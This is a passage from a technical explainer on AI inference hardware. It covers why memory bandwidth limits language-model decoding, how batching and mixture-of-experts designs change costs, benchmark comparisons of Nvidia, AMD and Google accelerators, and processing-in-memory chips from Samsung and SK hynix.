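# Cheaper AI inference hardware and who can run capable models

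## How a language model is run and why memory limits it

Inference is running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to get answers from it. Training is the earlier computation that produces the model. Anyone who wants to run a capable language model needs its weights, enough memory to hold them, and a machine that produces text at a speed and price the user can accept. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run, while other developers keep theirs private and sell access.

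Once someone has a model's weights, the remaining obstacle to running it is mostly memory. Modern processors multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them, and running a language model requires fetching a great many numbers. Engineers are trying to solve this with faster graphics processors, processors inside or beside memory chips, memory arrays that do the multiplication themselves, and chips built for a single model. How well and how soon these approaches work will directly affect who can run capable models.

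### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the processor multiplies an internal representation of the text by the weights, layer by layer, and then calculates a probability for every possible next token. One trip through all the layers is called a pass.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the processor takes in the whole prompt at once. It fetches a block of weights and applies it to every token of the prompt before fetching the next block, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the weights. In decode, the processor writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. It has to fetch all the weights again for each token, since they are far too large to stay on the processor chip. For Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese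 company Alibaba, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the processor fetches roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation in decode as in prefill.

The processor also keeps a record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, and reads it again for each new token. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the entire text every time. The cache grows with every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 516 KB per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to compress the cache using a technique it calls multi-head latent attention. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 52 GB for Llama 3.1 405B and 7 GB for DeepSeek-V3.

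### The decode ceiling

Because each token in decode requires a fresh reading of the weights, memory sets a simple upper limit on the speed that one user can get:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from its memory per second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates how it limits a model with 7 billion weights on Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model takes up 14 GB. The A100 reads 2,039 GB per second, so reading all the weights for each token takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 145 tokens per second. Each token also requires about 14 billion arithmetic operations, which the chip, rated at 312 trillion per second, could finish in 0.045 milliseconds. Its multiplying units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent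 of the time.

One way to ease the memory limit is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the amount of weight data that must be stored and read to a quarter. This loses some accuracy, though *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, describes the loss at three or four bits as minimal for one widely used method, GPTQ.

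Another is mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts. A small routing step picks eight of them for each token, and the model adds one shared expert that every token uses. DeepSeek-V3 is no longer new, but its developers have documented it unusually well, while the sizes of the leading closed models are undisclosed.

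At 4 bits per weight, a model of this shape needs about 336 GB of storage and 18.5 GB of reading per token. The speed this allows depends on the kind of memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give approximate figures for the main kinds. High bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies mounted right beside an AI processor. A stack of the HBM4 generation holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second. Seven stacks are just enough to hold the model, and together they read 11,466 GB per second, for a ceiling near 620 tokens per second. Nvidia's Rubin GPU carries eight stacks, so a single GPU has enough memory for the model. DDR5 is the ordinary main memory of desktop computers and servers, and a 64 GB module delivers 51 GB per second. Six modules can hold the model, with a ceiling near 16 tokens per second.

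Sixteen tokens per second is faster than most people read, but it is painfully slow for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. At that rate, 10,000 tokens take ten minutes, compared with 16 seconds at 620 tokens per second. Both speeds depend heavily on the mixture-of-experts design. If every token used all 671 billion weights, the six DDR5 modules would limit the model to less than one token per second.

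### How close real machines come

In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up 9 GB, which the processor reads for each new token along with 18.5 GB of weights. This lowers the HBM4 ceiling from 620 to about 420 tokens per second and the DDR5 ceiling from 16 to 11. The cache also has to fit in memory. Seven HBM4 stacks leave only half a gigabyte free, enough cache for about 7,000 tokens, so a practical machine would need the eighth stack.

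Software also limits speed, and surprisingly so on fast hardware. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving a single user on four Nvidia GPUs. Qwen-2.5-7B ran at about 81 percent of its ceiling on the L4, a modest card with 300 GB per second of bandwidth, but at only 27 percent on the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth. Chen attributes the shortfall to the host computer's central processor, which takes the same time to launch the many small programs in each pass however fast the memory is. An experiment partly supports this explanation. Replaying a recorded sequence of launches made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times faster. But the H100 still ran at about a third of its ceiling, so launch delays can hardly be the whole explanation.

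In the worked example, the HBM4 ceiling of 620 tokens per second means a pass lasts 1.6 milliseconds. Chen's best time on the H100 was 11.8 milliseconds, for a much smaller model that reads a similar amount of data per token. The HBM4 ceiling is therefore far above any speed Chen measured, but the DDR5 ceiling is a fair guide to what a careful user might get.

Chen's tests also show that the speedup from quantization depends on the program that runs the model. With 16-bit weights, the L4 needed 62 milliseconds per token. Three ways of running 4-bit weights took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds. Only the last came near the fourfold speedup expected from weights a quarter of the size.

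Large models usually run on several processors at once, so the links between them affect speed. Splitting a layer across chips lets each chip read only a share of the weights, but the chips must wait to pool their partial results several times per layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, written for the research institute Epoch, shows that this delay grows with the number of chips until adding more makes each token slower. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, a simple version of his model gives a top speed of 234 tokens per second, reached with 26 GPUs. He concludes that at scale, delay in the links constrains inference more than memory bandwidth does. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, estimate 2,100 tokens per second for the same model on 128 chips. Part of the difference comes from their use of smaller weights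 and faster memory, but most of it comes from the links. They assume that 128 chips can pool their results in 1.5 microseconds, while Erdil bases his delays on the timing of Nvidia's existing communication software.

Mixture-of-experts models put more load on the links between chips, because each token has to travel to whichever chips hold its experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with the 400-gigabit network links common in data centers, this traffic alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second per user. With the links inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the limit would be around 1,200, which they describe as purely theoretical. The two positions are compatible, because buyers usually get more memory bandwidth by adding chips, and slow links limit how much of that bandwidth they can use. Memory that lets a model fit on fewer chips therefore eases both the memory and network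 limits, a point Ma and Patterson also make.

Speculative decoding can get past this ceiling, which assumes that each pass yields one token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that agree with its own probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 has its own lightweight drafting layer. Zhao and colleagues report that the model accepts 80 to 90 percent of the drafted tokens, which makes generation 1.8 times faster.

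### Sharing the weights among users

Companies that serve many customers have a much stronger remedy, which is to batch many users' conversations into the same pass through the model. The processor then fetches each block of weights once and multiplies it with everyone's data. In the simplest case, Erdil takes the time for a pass to be the longer of two times: the time to read the weights, which doesn't depend on the number of users, and the time to do the arithmetic, which grows in proportion to the number of users. Until the two are equal, additional users add almost nothing to the cost of a pass. Beyond that point, they slow everyone down without making tokens any cheaper. For a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, Erdil's formula puts that point at about 300 users on an H100 with 16-bit weights.

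Mixture-of-experts models gain much less from the first few users, because two users' tokens usually go to different experts and the second user adds weights to fetch. According to *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025), a batch of N users is expected to need 256 × (1 − (31/32)^N) experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer. The experts hold nearly all the weights. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 11.3 billion weights in one layer's experts and 187 million in its attention part, which every token uses. Combining the formula with these counts gives the following, at 4 bits per weight and excluding the caches.

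| Users in the batch | Experts fetched per layer (of 256) | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token produced | The same for a dense model of 37 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18.5 GB | 18.5 GB | 18.5 GB |
| 8 | 57 | 82 GB | 10 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 32 | 163 | 217 GB | 6.8 GB | 0.58 GB |
| 128 | 252 | 330 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.14 GB |
| 1,024 | 256 | 336 GB | 0.33 GB | 0.02 GB |

Serving eight users together cuts the reading per token by less than half, whereas with a dense model it would cut it eightfold. Above about 128 users, each pass reads nearly the whole model, and only then does doubling the number of users roughly halve the reading per token. The formula assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts. In practice some experts are used more than others, so each pass fetches somewhat fewer experts than the formula predicts.

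Batching slows output for each user. On the seven HBM4 stacks, a batch of 128 would get about 35 passes per second, so total output would rise from 620 tokens per second to some 4,400, while each user's share would fall to 35. On the six DDR5 modules, every user would wait more than a second per token. Goedecke writes in *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally* that providers have to serve DeepSeek-V3 in this slow, high-volume way to get workable output from their GPUs.

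In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from April 2026, the head of the chip start-up MatX says that the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching. He estimates that DeepSeek's model needs two to three thousand simultaneous conversations to use the hardware fully, assuming that 32 of its 256 experts are active. DeepSeek's own figure is 8, and with its published counts of 37 billion active weights and 671 billion in total, Pope's formula gives about 5,400 conversations. Either number is small for a large provider and far out of reach for a household or small office.

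Measurements also show a large effect. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from each server of eight H100s in a twelve-server system. Zhao and colleagues cite a server with one consumer GPU, costing about $10,000, that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second, close to the DDR5 ceiling.

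The caches limit how far batching can go because each user needs a separate one. Davies and colleagues calculate that on Llama 3.1 405B, the caches for 32 users with 64,000 tokens each take up 504 GB, more than the model's weights at 8 bits. A compressed cache like DeepSeek's eases this limit considerably. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that compressed caches and mixture of experts, at large batch sizes, bring decode close to the point where memory and arithmetic limit it equally. Erdil likewise finds that arithmetic can become the limit before memory in long conversations for models with DeepSeek's kind of attention. Memory therefore limits decode least for the biggest providers and most for a person running a model alone, whose hardware must read the full 18.5 GB for every token.

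### The memory wall and the energy of moving data

Computer designers call the growing gap between processor speed and memory speed the memory wall. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, report that the computing speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. A 2022 GPU could therefore do nearly five times as much arithmetic per byte fetched from memory as a 2012 one. These figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but hardly at all for language models. For the 16-bit arithmetic that language models use, the published ratings of Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, show operations per byte roughly doubling, from about 150 to about 300. Pope, however, considers the ratio reasonably stable since the A100.

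The capacity of DRAM, the technology behind both DDR5 and HBM, is also growing more slowly than it used to. Ma and Patterson note that memory makers once quadrupled the capacity of a DRAM die every three to six years, but that the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten. Meanwhile, HBM, the fast kind, has become more expensive per gigabyte.

Fetching data takes energy as well as time. Ma and Patterson list an HBM4 stack at 40 watts and 1,638 GB per second, or about 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte. A DDR5 module at 12 watts and 51 GB per second uses about 235. *3D Long-Term Memories (LtRAMs) for Model-Resident Inference Architectures* (Dayo, Drewes and colleagues, 2026) assumes 0.16 picojoules per arithmetic operation on a current data-center chip. Fetching a 4-bit weight therefore uses about as much energy as 75 operations if it comes from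 HBM4, and more than 700 if it comes from DDR5. The DDR5 figure of 235 picojoules per byte fits an older, widely quoted estimate by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, repeated by Patel and Singh, that fetching 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, or 160 to 325 per byte. HBM uses about a tenth as much energy per byte, mainly because the data travels a few millimeters instead of several centimeters across a circuit board.

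For the model in the worked example, with one user, reading the weights for one token takes about 0.45 joules from HBM4 and 4.4 from DDR5, against roughly 0.012 joules for the arithmetic. Batching reduces the energy per token for reading the weights, just as it reduces the reading time. With 1,024 users, reading the weights from HBM4 takes only about 0.008 joules per token, less than the arithmetic, and reading a user's own cache of 8,000 tokens then takes more energy than either.

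## What today's graphics processors achieve

A new kind of inference chip has to compete with the data-center processors on sale when it reaches the market, and those improve every year. Most of them are Nvidia's GPUs. AMD's accelerators and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) use the same basic design, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside a large processor chip. Chipmakers have sped up inference on this design with better memory, arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits, and fast links that let dozens of chips run one model.

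### Faster memory and smaller numbers

Ma and Patterson list the limits of each HBM generation and the Nvidia GPUs that use it.

| HBM generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack | Largest stack | Nvidia GPU | Stacks per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB | A100 | 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB | H100 | 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB | Blackwell | 8 |
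| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB | Rubin | 8 |

Actual products differ from these limits. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell. That is about 22,000 GB per second, eleven times the A100's bandwidth. But Rubin has only 288 GB of memory, or 36 GB per stack. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 336 GB at 4 bits, so it needs two Rubin GPUs. It would fit on one if Rubin had eight 48 GB stacks.

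Smaller number formats speed up prefill as well as decode, because the processor can do more multiplications per second with them. The Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system does 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 10,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The later GB300 raises the 4-bit figure to 15,000 trillion, and the other two figures are unchanged.

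Rubin adds a format that stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight 8-bit values. Each block of 512 weights shares one table, which brings the total to 3.125 bits per weight. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, would shrink from about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,094 GB, and so from six Rubin GPUs to four. It is unsettled whether the model's answers would stay as good. The eight values can be placed wherever a block's weights cluster, but each table has to serve 512 weights, while Nvidia's own 4-bit format adjusts its scale for every 16.

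### Racks that work as one machine

The largest open-weight models need more memory than one GPU has, and some need more than an eight-GPU server has. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, the company's own connection. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that NVLink carries 900 GB per second for each GPU in each direction, 18 times as much as the ordinary network between servers.

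Mixture-of-experts models benefit most from being spread across many connected GPUs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion per token. Each of its expert layers has 384 experts, of which a token uses six plus a shared one. Dividing the experts among sixteen GPUs instead of four reduces the number each GPU holds from 96 per layer to 24, which frees memory for users' key-value caches. Tokens from all users on the sixteen GPUs are sent to the GPUs that hold the experts they need, so each time a GPU reads an expert's weights from memory, it serves more users. This technique, called wide expert parallelism, requires the GPUs to exchange data before and after every expert layer, hundreds of times per token. Over NVLink, the GPUs can exchange data while they compute, but over an ordinary network, users have to wait for the exchanges.

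Smaller models gain less from the racks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, which work through a task in many steps and reread a long history at each one. On MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion weights, ordinary eight-GPU servers delivered more per dollar than the racks did. Part of the reason was that the software directing requests to the right GPU could become the bottleneck in a large rack.

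Racks also make it easier to separate prefill from decode. When the two phases share GPUs, each long prompt sets off a burst of arithmetic that interrupts other users' output. Providers therefore run the phases on separate pools of GPUs, each sized and tuned for its own work, and the prefill pool sends each finished cache to the decode pool over NVLink. Chips can also specialize in one phase. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced as a prefill chip with plenty of arithmetic capacity and comparatively little memory bandwidth.

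### GB300 against GB200

In May 2026, SemiAnalysis used its open benchmark, InferenceX, to compare GB200 and GB300 racks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth and links as the GB200, but 1.5 times the memory (288 GB against 192 GB) and 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic performance. SemiAnalysis estimated that owning and running each GPU costs $2.65 an hour for the GB300 and $2.21 for the GB200, so the GB300 costs 20 percent more. On specifications alone, the GB300 should deliver at most 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as much output per dollar.

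At 27 tokens per second per user it delivered 2.31 times as much. The advantage depended heavily on speed. These are SemiAnalysis's figures for requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, with both kinds counted as output of the machine:

| Tokens per second per user | GB200, tokens per second per GPU | GB300, tokens per second per GPU | GB200, cost per million tokens | GB300, cost per million tokens |
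|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,835 | 10,608 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| 22 | 5,650 | 8,562 | $0.11 | $0.08 |
| 27 | 2,189 | 6,182 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| 32 | 1,661 | 3,570 | $0.36 | $0.21 |

SemiAnalysis attributes the extra gain to memory capacity. The model's weights take about 800 GB at 4 bits. Four GB200 GPUs have 768 GB of memory, so they can't hold the model, while four GB300 GPUs have 1,152 GB, which leaves room for caches. With that room, the GB300's prefill GPUs can process larger batches and keep a large decode pool busy. The GB300's best setup near 27 tokens per second served 3,072 requests at once, with 28 GPUs for prefill and 32 for decode.

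The explanation is plausible, but the published runs don't separate it from other possible causes. When the GB200 used 32 decode GPUs, it had only eight prefill GPUs. SemiAnalysis also ran the GB200 with 16 and 24 prefill GPUs, but only alongside eight decode GPUs. Some of the gap may therefore come from tuning.

These numbers go out of date quickly. The May runs reached at most about 74 tokens per second per user and didn't use speculative decoding. For an August update of the same model, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* reports that a million tokens cost $0.99 on the GB200 and $0.67 on the GB300 at 157 tokens per second. Software improvements alone gave Nvidia 2.7 times the output from the same hardware in the April 2026 round of MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

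### Rubin

Rubin racks reached customers in the second half of 2026. Published figures for their advantage over Blackwell range from under 1.5 times to 67 times, mostly because the comparisons use different speeds and different Blackwell systems.

Serving each user faster requires smaller batches, which cost more per token. On GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, SemiAnalysis measured the GB300 at $0.04 per million tokens when each user got 152 tokens per second and $0.18 when each got 274. Every machine has a speed beyond which its cost per token rises sharply. Rubin's is higher than Blackwell's, so comparing the two just past Blackwell's limit gives a very large cost ratio.

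CoreWeave, a cloud provider, published the first Rubin results in July 2026, from a pre-production rack running the older DeepSeek-R1. It reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack at 150 tokens per second per user, but the GB200 rack was running 2025 software. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's data, which they had not verified, with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300. Rubin's lead over the GB300 was about twofold up to 100 tokens per second and fourfold around 200. They estimated that Rubin costs $3.57 per GPU-hour to own, compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. Rubin's tokens came out about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200's up to 100 tokens per second, and about three times cheaper at 200.

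Nvidia's own figures are much larger. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin produces up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 on agent workloads, at token costs up to 35 times lower. The company's technical post places the 30-fold gain at 160 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a September test by SemiAnalysis, Rubin delivered up to 67 times as much per dollar as the GB300 at 170 tokens per second, but its modeled revenue per gigawatt was only 39 percent higher than that of the best GB300 setup (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*). A provider that can choose its speed will run the GB300 where it works well, so the 39 percent is the better guide to its gain, but one that has promised its users 170 tokens per second does need Rubin.

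In November, Nvidia (2026) published its scores, with the raw numbers, on MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that replays coding and office tasks and checks the answers as well as the speed. On Kimi K3, with each user getting at least 50 tokens per second, 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts, and 48 GB300 GPUs produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts. Rubin's output per kilowatt was 11 times higher, though its results were still provisional. The Rubin system served 1,024 requests at once, while the GB300 system got very little benefit from batching because it served only 48, one per GPU.

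The best evidence from ordinary use shows a smaller gain. The Russian-language report *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026) says that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, got up to 4.8 times the output of a GB200 rack when it ran its own model on CoreWeave's Rubin racks. SemiAnalysis estimated in July that a Rubin GPU costs $3.61 an hour and a GB200 GPU $1.86, so 4.8 times the output works out to about 2.5 times as much per dollar.

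### AMD and Google

AMD's MI355X has 1.5 times the memory of Nvidia's B200 and costs less to own, at $1.50 an hour against $1.73. The B200 is the GB200's GPU in an ordinary eight-GPU server. The 4-bit weights of Kimi K3 leave almost no room for caches in the 1,536 GB of eight B200s, while eight MI355Xs hold 2,304 GB. Quilici and colleagues found that on Kimi K3 the AMD chip, running AMD's own software, beat even the GB300 rack per dollar when a whole request took 40 to 60 seconds. On GLM 5.3 with widely used open software, at 150 tokens per second per user, Nvidia was up to five times more cost-efficient. The researchers attribute most of AMD's losses to its software. AMD also does not yet produce a rack-scale system in volume. SemiWiki, summarizing SemiAnalysis, expects small numbers of AMD's MI455X racks in late 2026 and volume production in 2027.

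Google's TPUs are harder to compare with GPUs because InferenceX had no TPU results as of August 2026. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a seventh-generation TPU at $1.03 an hour, less than half that of a GB300 GPU. Ibarra and colleagues say that messages take several times as long to travel between Blackwell GPUs as between TPUs, which matters when a model is split across many chips. Google buys TPUs in large numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

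### How fast the world's capacity is growing

Epoch estimates that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold so far, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

The second figure rests on Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the method, in which each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. With a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, each request takes up about 18 GB, so a chip's score depends heavily on memory capacity and bandwidth, along with links between chips and support for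 low-precision number formats. On this index, one GB300 GPU equals eight units of the H200, Nvidia's last GPU before Blackwell. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73 percent of its agent capacity. Google's seventh-generation TPUs supplied another 14 percent.

Epoch's 90 percent range for the 4.6-fold growth in total agent capacity is 4.2 to 5.1 times. That range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold, but the index leaves out software maturity. When Epoch checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. Epoch expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Rubin scores only 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on the index. At SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, Rubin delivers about 1.4 times the GB300's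 performance per dollar.

### What limits this path

All these machines depend on HBM. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks of denser dies are harder to make and package. Between 2022 and 2025, the cost of ordinary DDR4 memory fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth.

Rubin's GPU has 288 GB of memory, the same as the GB300's, and costs over 50 percent more per hour. A dollar therefore buys about a third less memory capacity but 1.8 times the bandwidth. The bandwidth gain will be hard to repeat. HBM4 doubled the number of data pins on each memory stack to 2,048, while the maximum stack height stayed at 16 dies. The stacks connect along the edges of the processor, which limits how many fit. Rubin has eight, the same number as Blackwell.

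Denser dies would help, but the capacity of HBM dies, like that of DRAM in general, is growing more slowly than it used to. The largest HBM die held 1 GB in 2016 and holds 4 GB in 2026. The memory shortage of 2026 has raised the price of every kind of memory, but Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary DRAM to keep diverging in the long run.

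## Processors placed inside or next to memory chips

In all the machines described so far, the weights have to travel from memory to a separate processor, over a connection much slower than the rate at which DRAM could supply them. A DRAM die is divided into many blocks of cells, called banks, that can be read at the same time but share a narrow path out of the die. A processor placed right beside the banks can use their combined bandwidth and saves most of the energy of moving the data.

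Ma and Patterson distinguish processing-in-memory (PIM), where the processor is on the same die as the memory, from processing-near-memory (PNM), where it is on a separate die stacked with the memory or placed close to it. Many papers and some manufacturers call both PIM. The distinction matters because factories tune the DRAM process for memory cells, so processors made with it are slower and use more power than those made with an ordinary logic process. Memory arrays whose cells do the arithmetic themselves are a different technology.

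### One multiplication in a memory chip

Samsung's LPDDR5X-PIM is a version of the low-power DRAM used in phones, with a small processor at each bank. A package has 16 GB of memory on four dies, with 16 processors on each die, or 64 in all. Suppose it has to multiply a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights by a vector of 4,096 numbers. At 4 bits per weight, the matrix takes up 8.4 MB.

Before the model runs, software divides the matrix among the banks. In the simplest division, each bank gets 64 complete rows, or 131 KB. The host, the phone's or server's main processor, then switches the memory from its normal mode to one where all the banks carry out the same command. It broadcasts the vector in short pieces because the registers beside each bank hold only a few numbers. The software has already cut each bank's rows into matching tiles. For each tile, every bank reads its weights 32 bytes at a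 time, multiplies them by the input numbers and adds the products to running totals. The banks store the totals in their own cells. Finally, the host returns the memory to normal mode and reads the totals.

According to ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the banks of one package together read 614 GB per second, eight times the 76.8 GB per second that the package can send out. Reading an 8.4 MB weight matrix inside the package therefore takes about 14 microseconds instead of 109. Only about 4 KB of input and 16 KB of totals cross the package's pins, instead of the whole matrix.

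Because each bank holds complete rows, its totals are finished results, and the host only has to put them in order. If the software splits each row across several banks, each bank produces only part of a total, and the parts have to be added together. The extra work can be worthwhile for small matrices, which don't have enough rows to keep all the banks busy. *LP5X-PIM Sim* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a Samsung study, reports that this kind of split was up to 1.65 times faster in simulation.

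In simulation, the full-size multiplication ran at most 6.2 times faster than reading the weights out, less than the eightfold difference in bandwidth, because sending the input, switching modes and storing totals all take time. The memory controller can also reorder commands, so the host may have to pause between tiles to keep the commands in order. With a pause of 150 nanoseconds, typical of a fast phone processor, the multiplication was still more than five times faster for most number formats, but only 4.1 times faster for the one with the smallest tiles.

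### What the products have achieved

*PIM Is All You Need* (Gu, Khadem and colleagues, 2025) gives specifications for three earlier products: UPMEM's memory modules, SK hynix's AiM, and Samsung's HBM-PIM. The table adds LPDDR5X-PIM and, for comparison, an ordinary HBM4 stack. The last column is the upper limit on decode speed for a model that fills the memory.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth to the outside | Bandwidth inside | Complete reads per second |
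|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPMEM, 8 modules | 64 GB | 150 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s | 16 |
| SK hynix AiM, 32 channels | 16 GB | 1,000 GB/s | 16,000 GB/s | 1,000 |
| Samsung HBM-PIM, 5 stacks | 30 GB | 1,500 GB/s | 12,300 GB/s | 410 |
| Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM, 1 package | 16 GB | 77 GB/s | 614 GB/s | 38 |
| Ordinary HBM4, 1 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | – | 34 |

By this measure, a package of phone memory with built-in processors is slightly faster than an HBM4 stack, but it holds a third as much data.

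Samsung tested LPDDR5X-PIM on its own accelerator chip for small devices, running Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. The model generated 81.3 tokens per second, compared with 27.0 on ordinary LPDDR5X. The whole run sped up by only 2.3 times, from 12.3 seconds to 5.4. Those figures are consistent with an answer of about 280 tokens plus two seconds of other work, probably prefill, that the new memory did not speed up. The threefold decode speedup is about what would result if the memory did 80 percent of the decode work six times faster and the rest took as long as before.

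SK hynix builds AiM on GDDR6, the memory in gaming graphics cards, and markets it as an accelerator card called AiMX. *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), a survey, reports that a prototype card produced 330 tokens per second for a single user of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model. That is about four times Chen's best speed on an H100 with models of similar size, and it exceeds the H100's theoretical ceiling of about 250 for this model at 16 bits. But it is only about a quarter of the card's own ceiling. The prototype's control chips ran the memory's outside connection at a sixth of its rated speed and did the work that AiM can't do. According to slides from SC23 (2023), a supercomputing conference, matrix-vector multiplication is 92 percent of the work for GPT-3, so even doing it instantly would make the whole model no more than about 12 times faster.

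SK hynix claimed that its 2023 demonstration with the larger OPT-13B produced responses more than ten times faster than GPU systems at a fifth of the power, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Unveils First Prototype of Generative AI Accelerator Card 'AiMX'*. That comparison is hard to interpret without the GPU model and the batch size.

PIM's extra bandwidth helps most when serving a single user. When a GPU batches requests from several users, it needs that bandwidth mainly for attention, the step that reads each user's own key-value cache. SK hynix has therefore narrowed AiMX's role. In *SK hynix AI-Specific Computing Memory Solution*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) assign attention to AiMX and the multiplications by weights to a GPU whenever there is more than one user. In 2025 the company demonstrated a server with four AiMX cards and two H100s, which ran the memory-bound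 work on the cards and the rest on the GPUs (SK hynix, 2025).

This works only if the cache is laid out to suit the computation. Attention compares the new token with a stored "key" vector for each earlier token, then takes a weighted sum of the corresponding "value" vectors. Kim and colleagues keep each key vector whole in one bank, so the bank can complete the comparison by itself. They split each value vector across all the banks, so each bank can sum its own component over all the earlier tokens.

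There is less evidence for the other two products. Samsung presented HBM-PIM in 2021 as a proof of concept. According to Wittig (2026), in *Processor Memory Integration*, slides from AMD's research arm, each memory access uses over 85 percent less energy than with ordinary HBM2 because the data no longer travels to the processor. UPMEM's modules have general-purpose processors that handle only integers, and eight modules together perform about half a trillion operations per second, less than a six-hundredth of an A100's rate on 16-bit numbers. Industrial News' *UPMEM selects Semidynamics RISC-V AI IP for Large Language Model Application* describes a planned successor whose chips would each perform 8 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

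### Logic under the memory

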